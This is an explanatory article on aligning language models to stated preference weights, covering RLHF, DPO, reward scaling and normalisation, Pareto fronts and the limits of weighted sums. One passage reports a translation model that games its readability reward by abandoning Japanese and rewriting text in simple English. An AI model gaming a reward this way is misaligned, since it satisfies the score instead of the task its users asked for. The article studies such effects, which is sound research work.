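# Aligning language models to known preference weights: methods that combine several rewards, and what happens when the weights are unknown

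## What does it mean to align a language model to stated preference weights?

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it has computed. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, then train it further so that its responses suit the people who use it. This further training, often called alignment, requires a standard for what makes a response good. People want responses to be helpful, harmless, brief, accurate and sometimes funny, and these standards can conflict. For example, a full answer to a question about making a bomb is helpful but harmful.

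Multi-objective alignment keeps the standards apart. Each becomes an objective with its own score, and a list of preference weights states how much each objective counts, say 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness. The task is to produce a model whose behaviour matches the list. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the list at the head of the prompt in plain English: "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." (Papers in the field also call the adjustable numbers inside a neural network its weights. "Parameters" is the less confusing name for those.)

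### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most of this work builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the technique into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human judgements of responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use the reward model to score responses the language model generates, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. RLHF came out of research on game-playing and control, where Christiano and colleagues in 2017 trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between stretches of play. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and OpenAI named it as the method behind ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, which also includes imitation of good answers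 and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

The human judgements are usually comparisons, because picking the better of two responses is easier than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback on many models. One model answered "Jacob Zuma" when asked who the South African president is. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second response.

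To get from choices to scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula.

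The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so comparisons can reveal only those differences. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. This is harmless with a single reward but becomes a problem with several, because a point from one reward model may not be equivalent to a point from another.

The formula also assumes that all annotators share one hidden reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. In practice, annotators differ in values, expertise and attention. An annotator who picks the better response overall must also weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and may do so differently each time. An ordinary reward model therefore contains an unstated trade-off between the two. Using a separate reward model for each, with stated weights, makes the trade-off explicit.

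### Training against the reward, with a penalty for drift

A reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it saw in training. A language model that chases its scores without restraint will find odd responses that score well and that no person would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes:

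maximise over π: E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here π is the policy, the language model treated as a rule that gives each response a probability, and E is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those responses. It is zero when π and π_ref agree and grows as they diverge. A large β keeps the trained model close to its starting point, and a small β lets it change more to increase reward. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, applied the penalty at every token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. The penalty also preserves some variety, since without it the model may end up giving only a single high-scoring answer. The usual algorithm for this training is proximal policy optimisation (PPO),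 which limits how far each update can move the policy.

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one, so π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a short derivation. Dividing the objective by −β means we now minimise the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. The reward can move inside the logarithm as a factor exp(r/β) on π_ref, and dividing that product by Z(x) makes it a probability distribution, π*. The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, so only the KL divergence matters. Its minimum is zero, reached only when the two distributions are identical, so the best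 policy is π*.

The smaller β is, the more strongly the optimal policy favors responses with higher reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0. The optimal policy gives the better response with probability 98% at β = 0.25, 73% at β = 1 and 56% at β = 4. A response that has zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the optimal policy, whatever its reward.

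The formula describes the optimum without providing a practical way to build it, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. PPO approximates the optimum by trial and error. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets round the sum by reading the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives:

r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

The troublesome term β·log Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two rewards, so the term cancels. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the training loss is then:

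−log σ( β·log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β·log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) )

Minimising this loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and makes the largest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. It requires no separate reward model and no sampling of responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the change of variables can express every reward function in terms of some policy, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, provided the reference model gives every response a non-zero probability.

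DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and assumes a single hidden reward. Liu and colleagues judge that an explicit reward model can be the better choice when comparisons are scarce or these assumptions fit badly. The inversion is also useful for multi-objective work. If a model was trained on a single objective, the log ratio between that model and its reference recovers the objective's reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt.

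### From one reward to several

With M objectives, a response receives a reward vector, r(x,y) = (r₁(x,y), …, r_M(x,y)), with one score per objective. The preference weights w = (w₁, …, w_M) are non-negative and sum to one. Any rule that turns the vector into a single number is a scalarisation. The commonest, which *Meta-Aligner* (2026) adopts like most work in the area, is the weighted sum:

r_w(x,y) = w₁·r₁(x,y) + … + w_M·r_M(x,y)

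Replacing r with r_w in the closed-form solution gives a separate optimal policy for each w. Under this scalarisation, aligning a model to stated weights means getting as close as possible to the optimal policy for those weights.

One model can also be worse than another whatever the weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions. One policy dominates another if its average score is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

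Suppose three models have average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness of (0.9, 0.3) for A, (0.6, 0.7) for B and (0.5, 0.6) for C. B dominates C because it scores higher on both objectives, so no one who cares about these two objectives has a reason to use C. The choice between A and B depends on the weights. At w = (0.8, 0.2), A has the higher weighted sum, 0.78 against 0.62. At w = (0.3, 0.7), B does, 0.67 against 0.48. Varying the weights moves the choice along the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model dominates, although a weighted sum can miss points where the front bends inwards.

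Nobody knows the true Pareto front for real language models, and better data or a better algorithm might push it outwards. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the fronts that different methods reach under the same training procedure. A claim that a model is "Pareto-optimal" is usually also relative to the methods and training procedure being compared.

### When the weights arrive, and what that costs

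The weights can come before training or at inference, when the model is already in use. If they come before training, the developer computes r_w and runs ordinary RLHF on it. This produces a model for that one weight vector, so a different balance requires a new run. If the weights come at inference, the developer has to prepare a system that can serve many weight vectors, including ones no one has asked for yet.

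Hayes and colleagues accept that a single policy is enough when the user's preferences are fully known and unlikely to change, but they object to how developers set weights in practice. An engineer guesses some weights, trains the model, looks at its behaviour and guesses again, which they call "a semi-blind manual process". The weights are hard to guess because outcomes may not change in proportion to them. Doubling the weight on a power station's output, for example, generally won't double the output. The process also leaves the decision to engineers, whereas in their example of a water reservoir it belongs to a government that must balance farmers, flood risk and electricity. The government could have chosen among outcomes instead of weights if it had seen the achievable trade-offs first.

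Serving many weight vectors has a price, and methods differ most visibly in how they pay it. Lee and colleagues sort them by the number of models they need:

- **One run per weight vector.** Multi-objective RLHF trains a fresh model on the weighted sum for each w.
- **One run per objective.** The developer trains a single-objective expert for each reward and combines the experts at inference, by averaging their parameters (rewarded soups) or by mixing their predictions of the next token (multi-objective decoding).
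- **One run in all.** A preference-conditioned model receives w as an input, through the prompt or through its parameters, and trains on many weight vectors at once.

The gap widens quickly with the number of objectives. If a developer wants to offer every weight vector in steps of 0.1, the training runs come to:

| Approach | 2 objectives | 3 objectives | 4 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run per weight vector | 11 | 66 | 286 |
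| One run per objective | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| One run in all | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mixing experts' predictions adds compute beyond the training runs, because all M models must run for every token of every response. Either way of combining experts also produces intermediate trade-offs that no training run optimised, so their quality depends on the combination rule. Training a preference-conditioned model does optimise these trade-offs, but the model has to learn the whole range of behaviours in one run. This can still save a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues report 8.95 GPU hours for their conditioned model, a tenth of what training a separate model for each weight vector took in their experiments.

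Adapters reduce all of these requirements. An adapter is a small set of added parameters that a developer trains while the base model stays frozen. The standard kind comes from *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of big matrices, and LoRA corrects each chosen matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, a rank-k correction to a matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs has k·(n_in + n_out) parameters, while the full matrix has n_in·n_out. With 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 parameters instead of about 16.8 million. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the GPU memory. A developer can therefore store several experts as one base model plus a small adapter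 file for each.

### From reinforcement learning to language models

Research on combining several rewards began decades before language models. With a single reward, the Bellman equations find the best achievable value in a decision problem with many steps by working backwards from the end. *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (White, 1982) extended these equations to reward vectors, so that each step yields a set of undominated values instead of one number. *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* (Mifrani, 2023) showed that this extension can fail. In a small problem with 64 policies, White's equations return 13 outcomes as undominated, but a full search finds only six. The equations do hold when each action fully determines the next state, as in text generation, where the next state is the old text plus the chosen token.

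Later researchers examined when such sets are needed. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, identified three situations in which reducing the problem to a single objective is impossible, infeasible or undesirable. Hayes and colleagues extended the list to six. They distinguish known preferences, which require one policy, from unknown or changing preferences, which require a coverage set. A coverage set is a collection that includes a best policy for every preference that might arise.

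Keeping a separate policy for each member of the set becomes unwieldy as problems grow. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) trained one neural network that takes both the preference weights and the current state as inputs. Their update rule lets experience from one weighting improve behaviour under another. After training, the network can act on weights supplied by a person or estimate hidden ones from a few trials. One of their four test problems was close to that of aligning a language model: a dialogue assistant whose users might care more about completing the task or more about brevity.

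Rame and colleagues applied the multi-policy approach to large language models in 2023, using LLaMA-7b with LoRA adapters. They argued that deciding the trade-off before training shifts responsibility to engineers and hides the choice from everyone else. They treated a separate training run for each weighting as the compute-heavy baseline, and proposed training one expert model per reward instead and setting the balance once the user's preference is known.

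## How are several rewards combined into one, and what does a weight mean?

With two objectives, the weighted sum leaves only one number to choose. If helpfulness gets a weight of w, harmlessness gets the remaining 1 − w, and a response's total is:

w·(helpfulness) + (1 − w)·(harmlessness)

Suppose a model could give three replies to a question about a dangerous chemical. Two reward models score them for helpfulness and harmlessness as A = (8, 2), B = (5, 6) and C = (1, 9). A answers in full, C refuses, and B is a compromise that explains the chemistry and leaves out the recipe. Their totals are:

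- A: 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w
- B: 5w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − w
- C: 1w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 8w

B scores higher than A when 6 − w > 2 + 6w, so w < 4/7. B scores higher than C when 6 − w > 9 − 8w, so w > 3/7. The compromise therefore scores highest only when the helpfulness weight is between 3/7 and 4/7 (about 0.43 and 0.57). Above that range the full answer scores highest, and below it the refusal does.

The weights act as an exchange rate between the two rewards. One point of helpfulness is worth w/(1 − w) points of harmlessness, which is one point at w = 0.5 and four points at w = 0.8. Moving from A to B loses 3 points of helpfulness and gains 4 of harmlessness, so it increases the combined reward as long as a point of helpfulness is worth less than 4/3 of a point of harmlessness.

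### Weights depend on the scale of the rewards

Now multiply every helpfulness score by ten, so that A = (80, 2), B = (50, 6) and C = (10, 9). The replies are the same and so is their order on each objective. But B now wins only when w lies between 3/43 and 2/17, or about 0.07 and 0.12. A developer who asks for an even balance, w = 0.5, gets the full answer with the recipe in it. A weight has no meaning apart from the scale of the reward it multiplies. (Adding a constant to a reward is harmless, since it raises every total by the same amount.)

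Rewards used in practice rarely share a scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores depends on how consistently annotators prefer one to the other. If 90% of them pick the same response as safer, the gap in harmlessness is 2.2 points. If 60% pick the same response as more helpful, the gap in helpfulness is only 0.4 points. Harmlessness then affects the total more because annotators agree more about it, even if they don't care more about it. When a program computes the reward, the programmer chooses its range. In *GDPO*, for example, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 to train models to use software tools.

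In training, how much a reward varies matters more than its nominal range. Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples a group of responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average total reward from each response's total, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that response's probability.

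Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that when GRPO adds up several rewards, those that vary more dominate the advantage. For uncorrelated rewards and a very large group, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to two such rewards, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, and the model learns almost entirely from the second reward.

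Ichihara and colleagues also saw this happen in translation from English to Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other measured how easy the Japanese was to read, and the readability scores varied more. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, then stopped using Japanese characters altogether. It rewrote one passage in simple English instead of translating it, and the result scored 0.99 for readability. Across the test set, the model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred its output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers standardised each reward separately before adding them, the judge preferred the trained model's output 68.8% of the time, and both scores rose slightly.

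### Putting rewards on a common scale

**Min-max rescaling** subtracts the lowest score on an objective and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so every reward runs from 0 to 1. In the example, A becomes (1, 0), B becomes (4/7, 4/7) and C becomes (0, 1), and multiplying the original helpfulness scores by ten doesn't change these values. The weights then set how much going from the lowest to the highest score on one objective counts relative to doing so on another.

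The developer can also set the end points by hand. *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) does this for reading level. Text at fourth-grade level or below scores 1, text at ninth-grade level or above scores 0, and the score falls evenly between those levels. The safety reward is one minus the highest probability that a classifier gives to any of six kinds of unsafe content. Safety has a weight of 0.95 and readability a weight of 0.05. Both scales have a plain meaning, so the weights do too. Simplifying a text from ninth-grade to fourth-grade level makes up for a rise of about 5 percentage points in the classifier's highest probability of unsafe content.

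**Standardising** subtracts the average score on an objective and divides by the standard deviation. The weights then apply to how many standard deviations a response is above or below average on each objective. If the developer computes the average and standard deviation once, from a large sample of responses, and keeps them fixed throughout training, a raw point on one objective is worth the same number of raw points on another for every prompt.

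**Standardising within a group** computes them afresh for each prompt. This is the approach of GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, which changes the order of operations in GRPO:

1. Sample a group of responses to one prompt and score each response on every objective.
2. For each objective separately, subtract the group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation.
3. Multiply the standardised scores by the weights and add them.
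4. Standardise these sums again over the whole batch of prompts, so that they don't grow as the developer adds objectives.

The new order also preserves information that GRPO loses. Suppose there are two groups of two responses, scored on two equally weighted rewards that are each 0 or 1. In both groups the worse response earns neither reward, but the better response earns one reward in the first group and both in the second. GRPO adds the rewards before standardising, so it gives the better response an advantage of 0.71 in both groups. With GDPO the sums after step 3 are 0.71 and 1.41, so earning both rewards counts for more. On the tool-use task, averaged over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation also separates the two groups, but the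 models trained that way never produced the correct format.

**Rank statistics** keep only the order of the scores. On each objective, a response's new score is the share of the other responses it beats. Any transformation that preserves the order leaves this result unchanged, even one that stretches some parts of the scale more than others. However, a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. In the example, A becomes (1, 0), B becomes (0.5, 0.5) and C becomes (0, 1), so B ties with A and C at w = 0.5 and loses to one of them at any other weight.

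Lee and colleagues soften this by replacing each yes-or-no comparison with σ(τ·gap), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula and τ sets its sharpness. With τ = 1, the value they use, B wins between about 0.48 and 0.52. They use these ranks only to choose which weight vectors to train on next, and they train the language model itself on the raw weighted sum. Replacing the ranks with min-max rescaling made little difference to their results.

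All of these repairs have a side effect, which shows up if the model also produces a fourth, garbled reply D = (−27, 2). No one would choose D, because A is just as harmless and far more helpful. The table gives the helpfulness weights for which B wins.

| Treatment of the scores | Original scores | Helpfulness × 10 | Original scores, with D added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43–0.57 | 0.07–0.12 | 0.43–0.57 |
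| Min-max | 0.43–0.57 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.79–0.87 |
| Standardised | 0.43–0.57 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Ranks | never | never | 0.50–0.67 |

The raw sum depends on the units but not on D. Normalising removes the dependence on units, but the sums then depend on which other replies are in the sample. Including D widens the range of helpfulness scores, which shrinks the normalised difference between A and B, so helpfulness needs a much larger weight to have the same effect. Fixed end points or statistics avoid this problem if the developer knows good values in advance.

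### Does normalisation improve the trade-offs?

The effect of GDPO's step 2 depends on the rewards. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) trained LambdaMix, a preference-conditioned model that uses the weights to mix adapters, with and without this step. Both versions kept the batch standardisation of step 4. They ran each version at eleven weight vectors and measured its hypervolume, the area of reward space that its outcomes dominate relative to a fixed reference point.

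| Model | Helpfulness and harmlessness: with / without | Mathematics and format: with / without | Rewriting: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | **0.763** / 0.703 | **0.529** / 0.514 | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | **0.791** / 0.768 | 0.656 / **0.737** | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | **0.874** / 0.848 | **0.810** / 0.759 | 0.386 / **0.438** |
| Qwen3.6-27B | **0.855** / 0.827 | 0.890 / **0.898** | 0.446 / **0.455** |

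Normalisation raised the hypervolume on all four models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For mathematics, where the model had to solve a problem correctly while obeying two constraints such as "at most 40 words", it raised the hypervolume on two models and lowered it on the other two. It lowered it on both models for the third task, rewriting a comment to hide clues about its author while keeping the wording. The last two test sets were small (300 problems and 111 comments), so I would not read much into the two gaps of less than 0.01 for Qwen3.6-27B, but the other losses are larger.

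The likely reason is that the helpfulness and harmlessness scores came from learned reward models with no fixed range, whereas the rewards in the other two tasks already lay between 0 and 1. Karouzos and Aletras point out that standardising those rewards again can shift a balance that was already reasonable, because it magnifies differences on any objective where a group's responses score nearly alike. If four responses in one of their groups of eight earn one yes-or-no reward and seven earn another, the standard deviations are 0.53 and 0.35, so at equal weights a point on the second reward counts 1.5 times as much as a point on the first. With another prompt the ratio may be reversed. The same w therefore stands for a different exchange rate from prompt to prompt, and training need not maximise any fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards.

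Normalisation can make the effect of the weights more predictable even when it lowers the hypervolume. On the rewriting task with Qwen3.6-27B, giving more weight to hiding the author's attributes lowered the score for hiding them in three cases without normalisation and in none with it.

### How the KL penalty changes the effect of a weight

Weights also interact with β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Putting the weighted sum into the closed-form solution for the optimal policy gives:

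π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(w₁r₁(x,y)/β)·…·exp(w_M r_M(x,y)/β)

In the optimal policy, every weight appears divided by β. Badrinath and colleagues likewise derive that when a developer adds a reward with weight α to one learned from human preferences, α enters the solution only as α/β. Doubling all the weights and doubling β therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Scaling one reward relative to the others changes the trade-off between objectives, while scaling them all together changes how far the model moves from its starting point.

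In the three-reply example at w = 0.5, the totals are 5 for A, 5.5 for B and 5 for C. If the reference model gives all three the same probability, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 picks B 99% of the time. At β = 1 it picks B only 45% of the time, and A and C 27% each. The weights make B the best reply in both cases, but at β = 1 a user would often get A or C.

Because the weights sum to one, going from two equally weighted objectives to three lowers each weight from 1/2 to 1/3. At the same β, each of the original objectives then pulls the model a third less strongly.

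Some methods allow negative weights. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a preference as a direction in reward space, a vector v whose squared entries sum to one. Its method, Directional Preference Alignment, scores a response with the weighted sum v₁r₁ + v₂r₂. With helpfulness and verbosity as the objectives, v = (0.8, −0.6) represents a preference for helpful, concise answers, and v = (0.8, 0.6) represents a preference for helpful, detailed ones. Weights that are non-negative and sum to one can't represent both preferences unless the developer adds brevity as a separate objective.

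A unit-length vector whose entries are all positive can be converted to weights that sum to one by dividing each entry by their sum, so that (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.57, 0.43). Both versions rank responses identically, so either works for Wang and colleagues, whose training picks the highest-scoring of several sampled responses. The choice matters when there is a KL penalty, because the two versions scale the combined reward differently. An even balance is (0.71, 0.71) at unit length and (0.5, 0.5) when the weights sum to one, so at the same β the unit-length version makes the reward 1.41 times as large relative to the penalty. At (1, 0) the two versions are the same. A user who turns a unit-length vector from one objective towards an even balance therefore also increases the reward's overall strength relative to the penalty.

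### Rules that are not weighted sums

Even when rewards are on a common scale, changing a weight may barely change the model's behaviour if one objective is much easier than the other. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another, easier to earn, for staying within 4,000 tokens. They held the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 should have allowed more long answers, but the share of over-long answers on AIME, a competition mathematics test, moved by no more than 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only when they cut the weight to 0.25.

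Changing the reward worked better. The model received the length reward only when its answer was also correct, so it could no longer earn that reward with short wrong answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original model's 85.6%. Lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of over-long answers. Because brevity counts only when the answer is correct, the combined score is a nonlinear scalarisation of the two original rewards rather than a weighted sum.

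An earlier example did without weights altogether. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's language models of that name, describes a switch between a safety reward model and a helpfulness reward model, both of which give scores between 0 and 1:

- If the developers had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if the response's safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score.
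- Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses flagged at the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision), but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses (recall). The tags on risky prompts were meant to cover some of the unsafe responses it missed.

A weighted sum sets a rate at which extra helpfulness can make up for low safety, but the switch has no such rate. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14 however helpful it is. Above the threshold, extra safety does not raise the reward, so a response that scores 0.16 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.9.

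Scale still matters, because the rule ranks scores from two different models together. A perfectly safe but useless response, with a helpfulness score of 0.05, gets a lower reward than the unsafe response at 0.14. Meta's developers also had to match the combined reward to the KL penalty. They converted the scores from the 0-to-1 range back to an unbounded scale and standardised them, then set β to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Karouzos and Aletras used 0.2 for LambdaMix, but these values aren't directly comparable because the two projects used different training algorithms and treated the rewards differently.

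## Which trade-offs can a weighted sum reach?

Every policy that maximises a weighted sum of rewards with positive weights is Pareto-optimal, but a Pareto-optimal outcome may not maximise any weighted sum.

The proof of the positive half is short. Let R_i(π) be a policy's average score on objective i. Suppose π maximises the weighted sum and some other policy π′ dominates it. Then R_i(π′) ≥ R_i(π) for every objective, and the inequality is strict for at least one. Multiplying each inequality by its positive weight and adding them up gives:

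w₁R₁(π′) + … + w_M R_M(π′) > w₁R₁(π) + … + w_M R_M(π)

So π did not maximise the sum after all, which is a contradiction.

The argument works for any set of policies, whether that means every conceivable model or only those a particular adapter can represent. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves it in this general form and shows that when a weight is zero, the guarantee is only that no other policy is strictly better on every objective. For example, at w = (1, 0), replies scoring (8, 2) and (8, 0) have the same weighted sum, so the maximiser could be the worse of the two.

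### A compromise that no weight selects

A small change to the three replies in the previous section shows how the converse fails. The compromise B drops from (5, 6) to 4 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, while the full answer A stays at (8, 2) and the refusal C at (1, 9). Neither A nor C dominates B, since A is less harmless and C is less helpful. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, the totals are 2 + 6w for A, 5 − w for B and 9 − 8w for C.

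B beats A only when w < 3/7 and beats C only when w > 4/7, so no value of w makes B the best reply. As w rises, the best reply switches directly from C to A at w = 0.5, where A and C each total 5 and B totals 4.5.

A graph with one objective on each axis shows why. A and C lie on the line where the two scores add up to 10. The old B, with a sum of 11, was above that line, and the new B, with a sum of 9, is below it. Maximising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line in from the high scores until it touches a reply. The weights set the line's slope, but at any slope the line touches A or C before it reaches the new B. *A Framework for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Completed Scalarization Functions* (Tran, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1997 paper by Das and Dennis for this limitation.

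### Randomising fills the gap on average

The example assumes that the model must settle on one reply. A language model draws its replies at random, so it can also mix them. If it gives A with probability 3/7 and C with probability 4/7, its average scores are:

- helpfulness: (3/7)·8 + (4/7)·1 = 4
- harmlessness: (3/7)·2 + (4/7)·9 = 6

A mixture with average rewards of (4, 6) dominates always giving B, which has rewards of (4, 5). If mixtures count as policies, always giving B is not Pareto-optimal in average reward, so nothing is lost if maximizing the weighted sum never selects it.

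This holds well beyond the example. A mixture of two policies has average scores on the straight line between theirs, so free mixing makes the set of achievable averages convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points. Grand-Clément proves that when this set is convex, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. For any Pareto-optimal outcome, the outcomes that are better on every objective form a convex region that no policy can reach. A straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two objectives) can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap, and the slope of the line between this region and the achievable set gives the weights.

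The condition holds when the objectives differ only in how they reward the same process, as when several reward models score the same text. Hayes and colleagues also note that if policies can randomise, a set containing a best policy for every weight vector is enough to construct the whole Pareto front.

Setting the weights is still an awkward way to get a mixture. At w = 0.5, A, C and every mixture of the two have the same weighted sum, so the weight doesn't determine which mixture training will produce. At any other weight, either A or C alone has the highest sum. Roijers and colleagues explain that a weighted sum always has a best policy that does not randomise.

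The mixture also has a practical drawback, because nobody receives the average reply. If 700 people ask the question, about 300 get the full recipe and 400 get a refusal, whereas B would give all 700 a partial answer. If the harm comes from the worst replies, those 300 recipes may matter more than an extra point of average harmlessness. A developer who requires a harmlessness of at least 5 from every reply would have to choose B over the mixture.

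Averaging over prompts can hide the same pattern without any randomness. Suppose seven questions each have replies with these scores. A model that always answers three of them in full and refuses the other four also averages (4, 6). Researchers usually plot Pareto fronts from averages over many prompts, so a point in the middle of such a front doesn't show that the model gives compromise replies.

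### What the KL penalty changes

The KL penalty breaks the tie between mixtures, because the closed-form solution fixes each reply's probability in proportion to π_ref·exp(total/β). Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability, β = 1 and the objectives have equal weights. Then:

P(B) = e^4.5 / (e^5 + e^4.5 + e^5) ≈ 0.23

The model produces A and C about 38% of the time each and B almost a quarter of the time, although no choice of weights gives B the highest weighted sum. The model's average scores are (4.38, 5.38), higher on both rewards than always giving B. An even mix of A and C would average (4.5, 5.5), but the model scores lower because it stays closer to the reference model.

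How often the optimal policy gives B depends on β and on the reference model. With the same uniform reference, it gives B 0.3% of the time at β = 0.1 and 31% at β = 4. If the reference model gives B 80% of the time, and A and C 10% each, the optimal policy gives B 71% of the time at β = 1 and 3% at β = 0.1. A developer who wants compromise replies can therefore start from a model that tends to write them and make the penalty strong enough to keep the policy close to that model.

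The penalty also removes the sudden switch from C to A. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that under standard conditions each weight has exactly one optimal policy, which changes continuously with the weight. If each objective is defined as its reward minus the KL penalty, every Pareto-optimal outcome is then optimal for some weight.

### How limited models and imperfect training reopen the gap

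These results assume that the policy can assign any probabilities to any replies. A real network has a fixed number of parameters, and an adapter has far fewer. For example, a very simple model might have a single adjustable number that, as it increases, moves probability first from C to B and then from B to A. This model can mix C with B, or B with A, but it can't mix C with A. It therefore can't produce the mixture that scores (4, 6), so B is Pareto-optimal among the outcomes it can produce, and again no weight selects B. Large language models are much more flexible, but nothing guarantees that the set of outcomes they can reach is convex.

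Training can also miss trade-offs that a weighted sum can reach. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated robots, using PPO to train a single policy that took the weights as an input. PPO clips its updates, so once an action's probability has risen past a set limit, a positive advantage no longer pushes it higher. Suppose an action has an advantage of +1 on one objective and −0.9 on another, with equal weights. The weighted advantage is +0.05, so ordinary PPO makes no update for that action once its probability is past the limit.

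Ambadkar and colleagues clip each objective separately and apply the weights afterwards. The positive advantage then contributes nothing, but the negative one still contributes −0.45 and pushes the action's probability back down. The weighted sum is slightly positive for this action, so the new update departs from the weighted objective, and the case for it rests on experimental results.

On a simulated humanoid that had to trade speed against energy use, summing the advantages first left only one undominated outcome across all the weights, with a hypervolume of 150,000. Separate clipping produced a range of trade-offs and a hypervolume of 376,000, but the policy again collapsed to one outcome without a term that rewards different behaviour for different weights. All of these versions were meant to follow weighted sums, so the missing trade-offs came from the training method.

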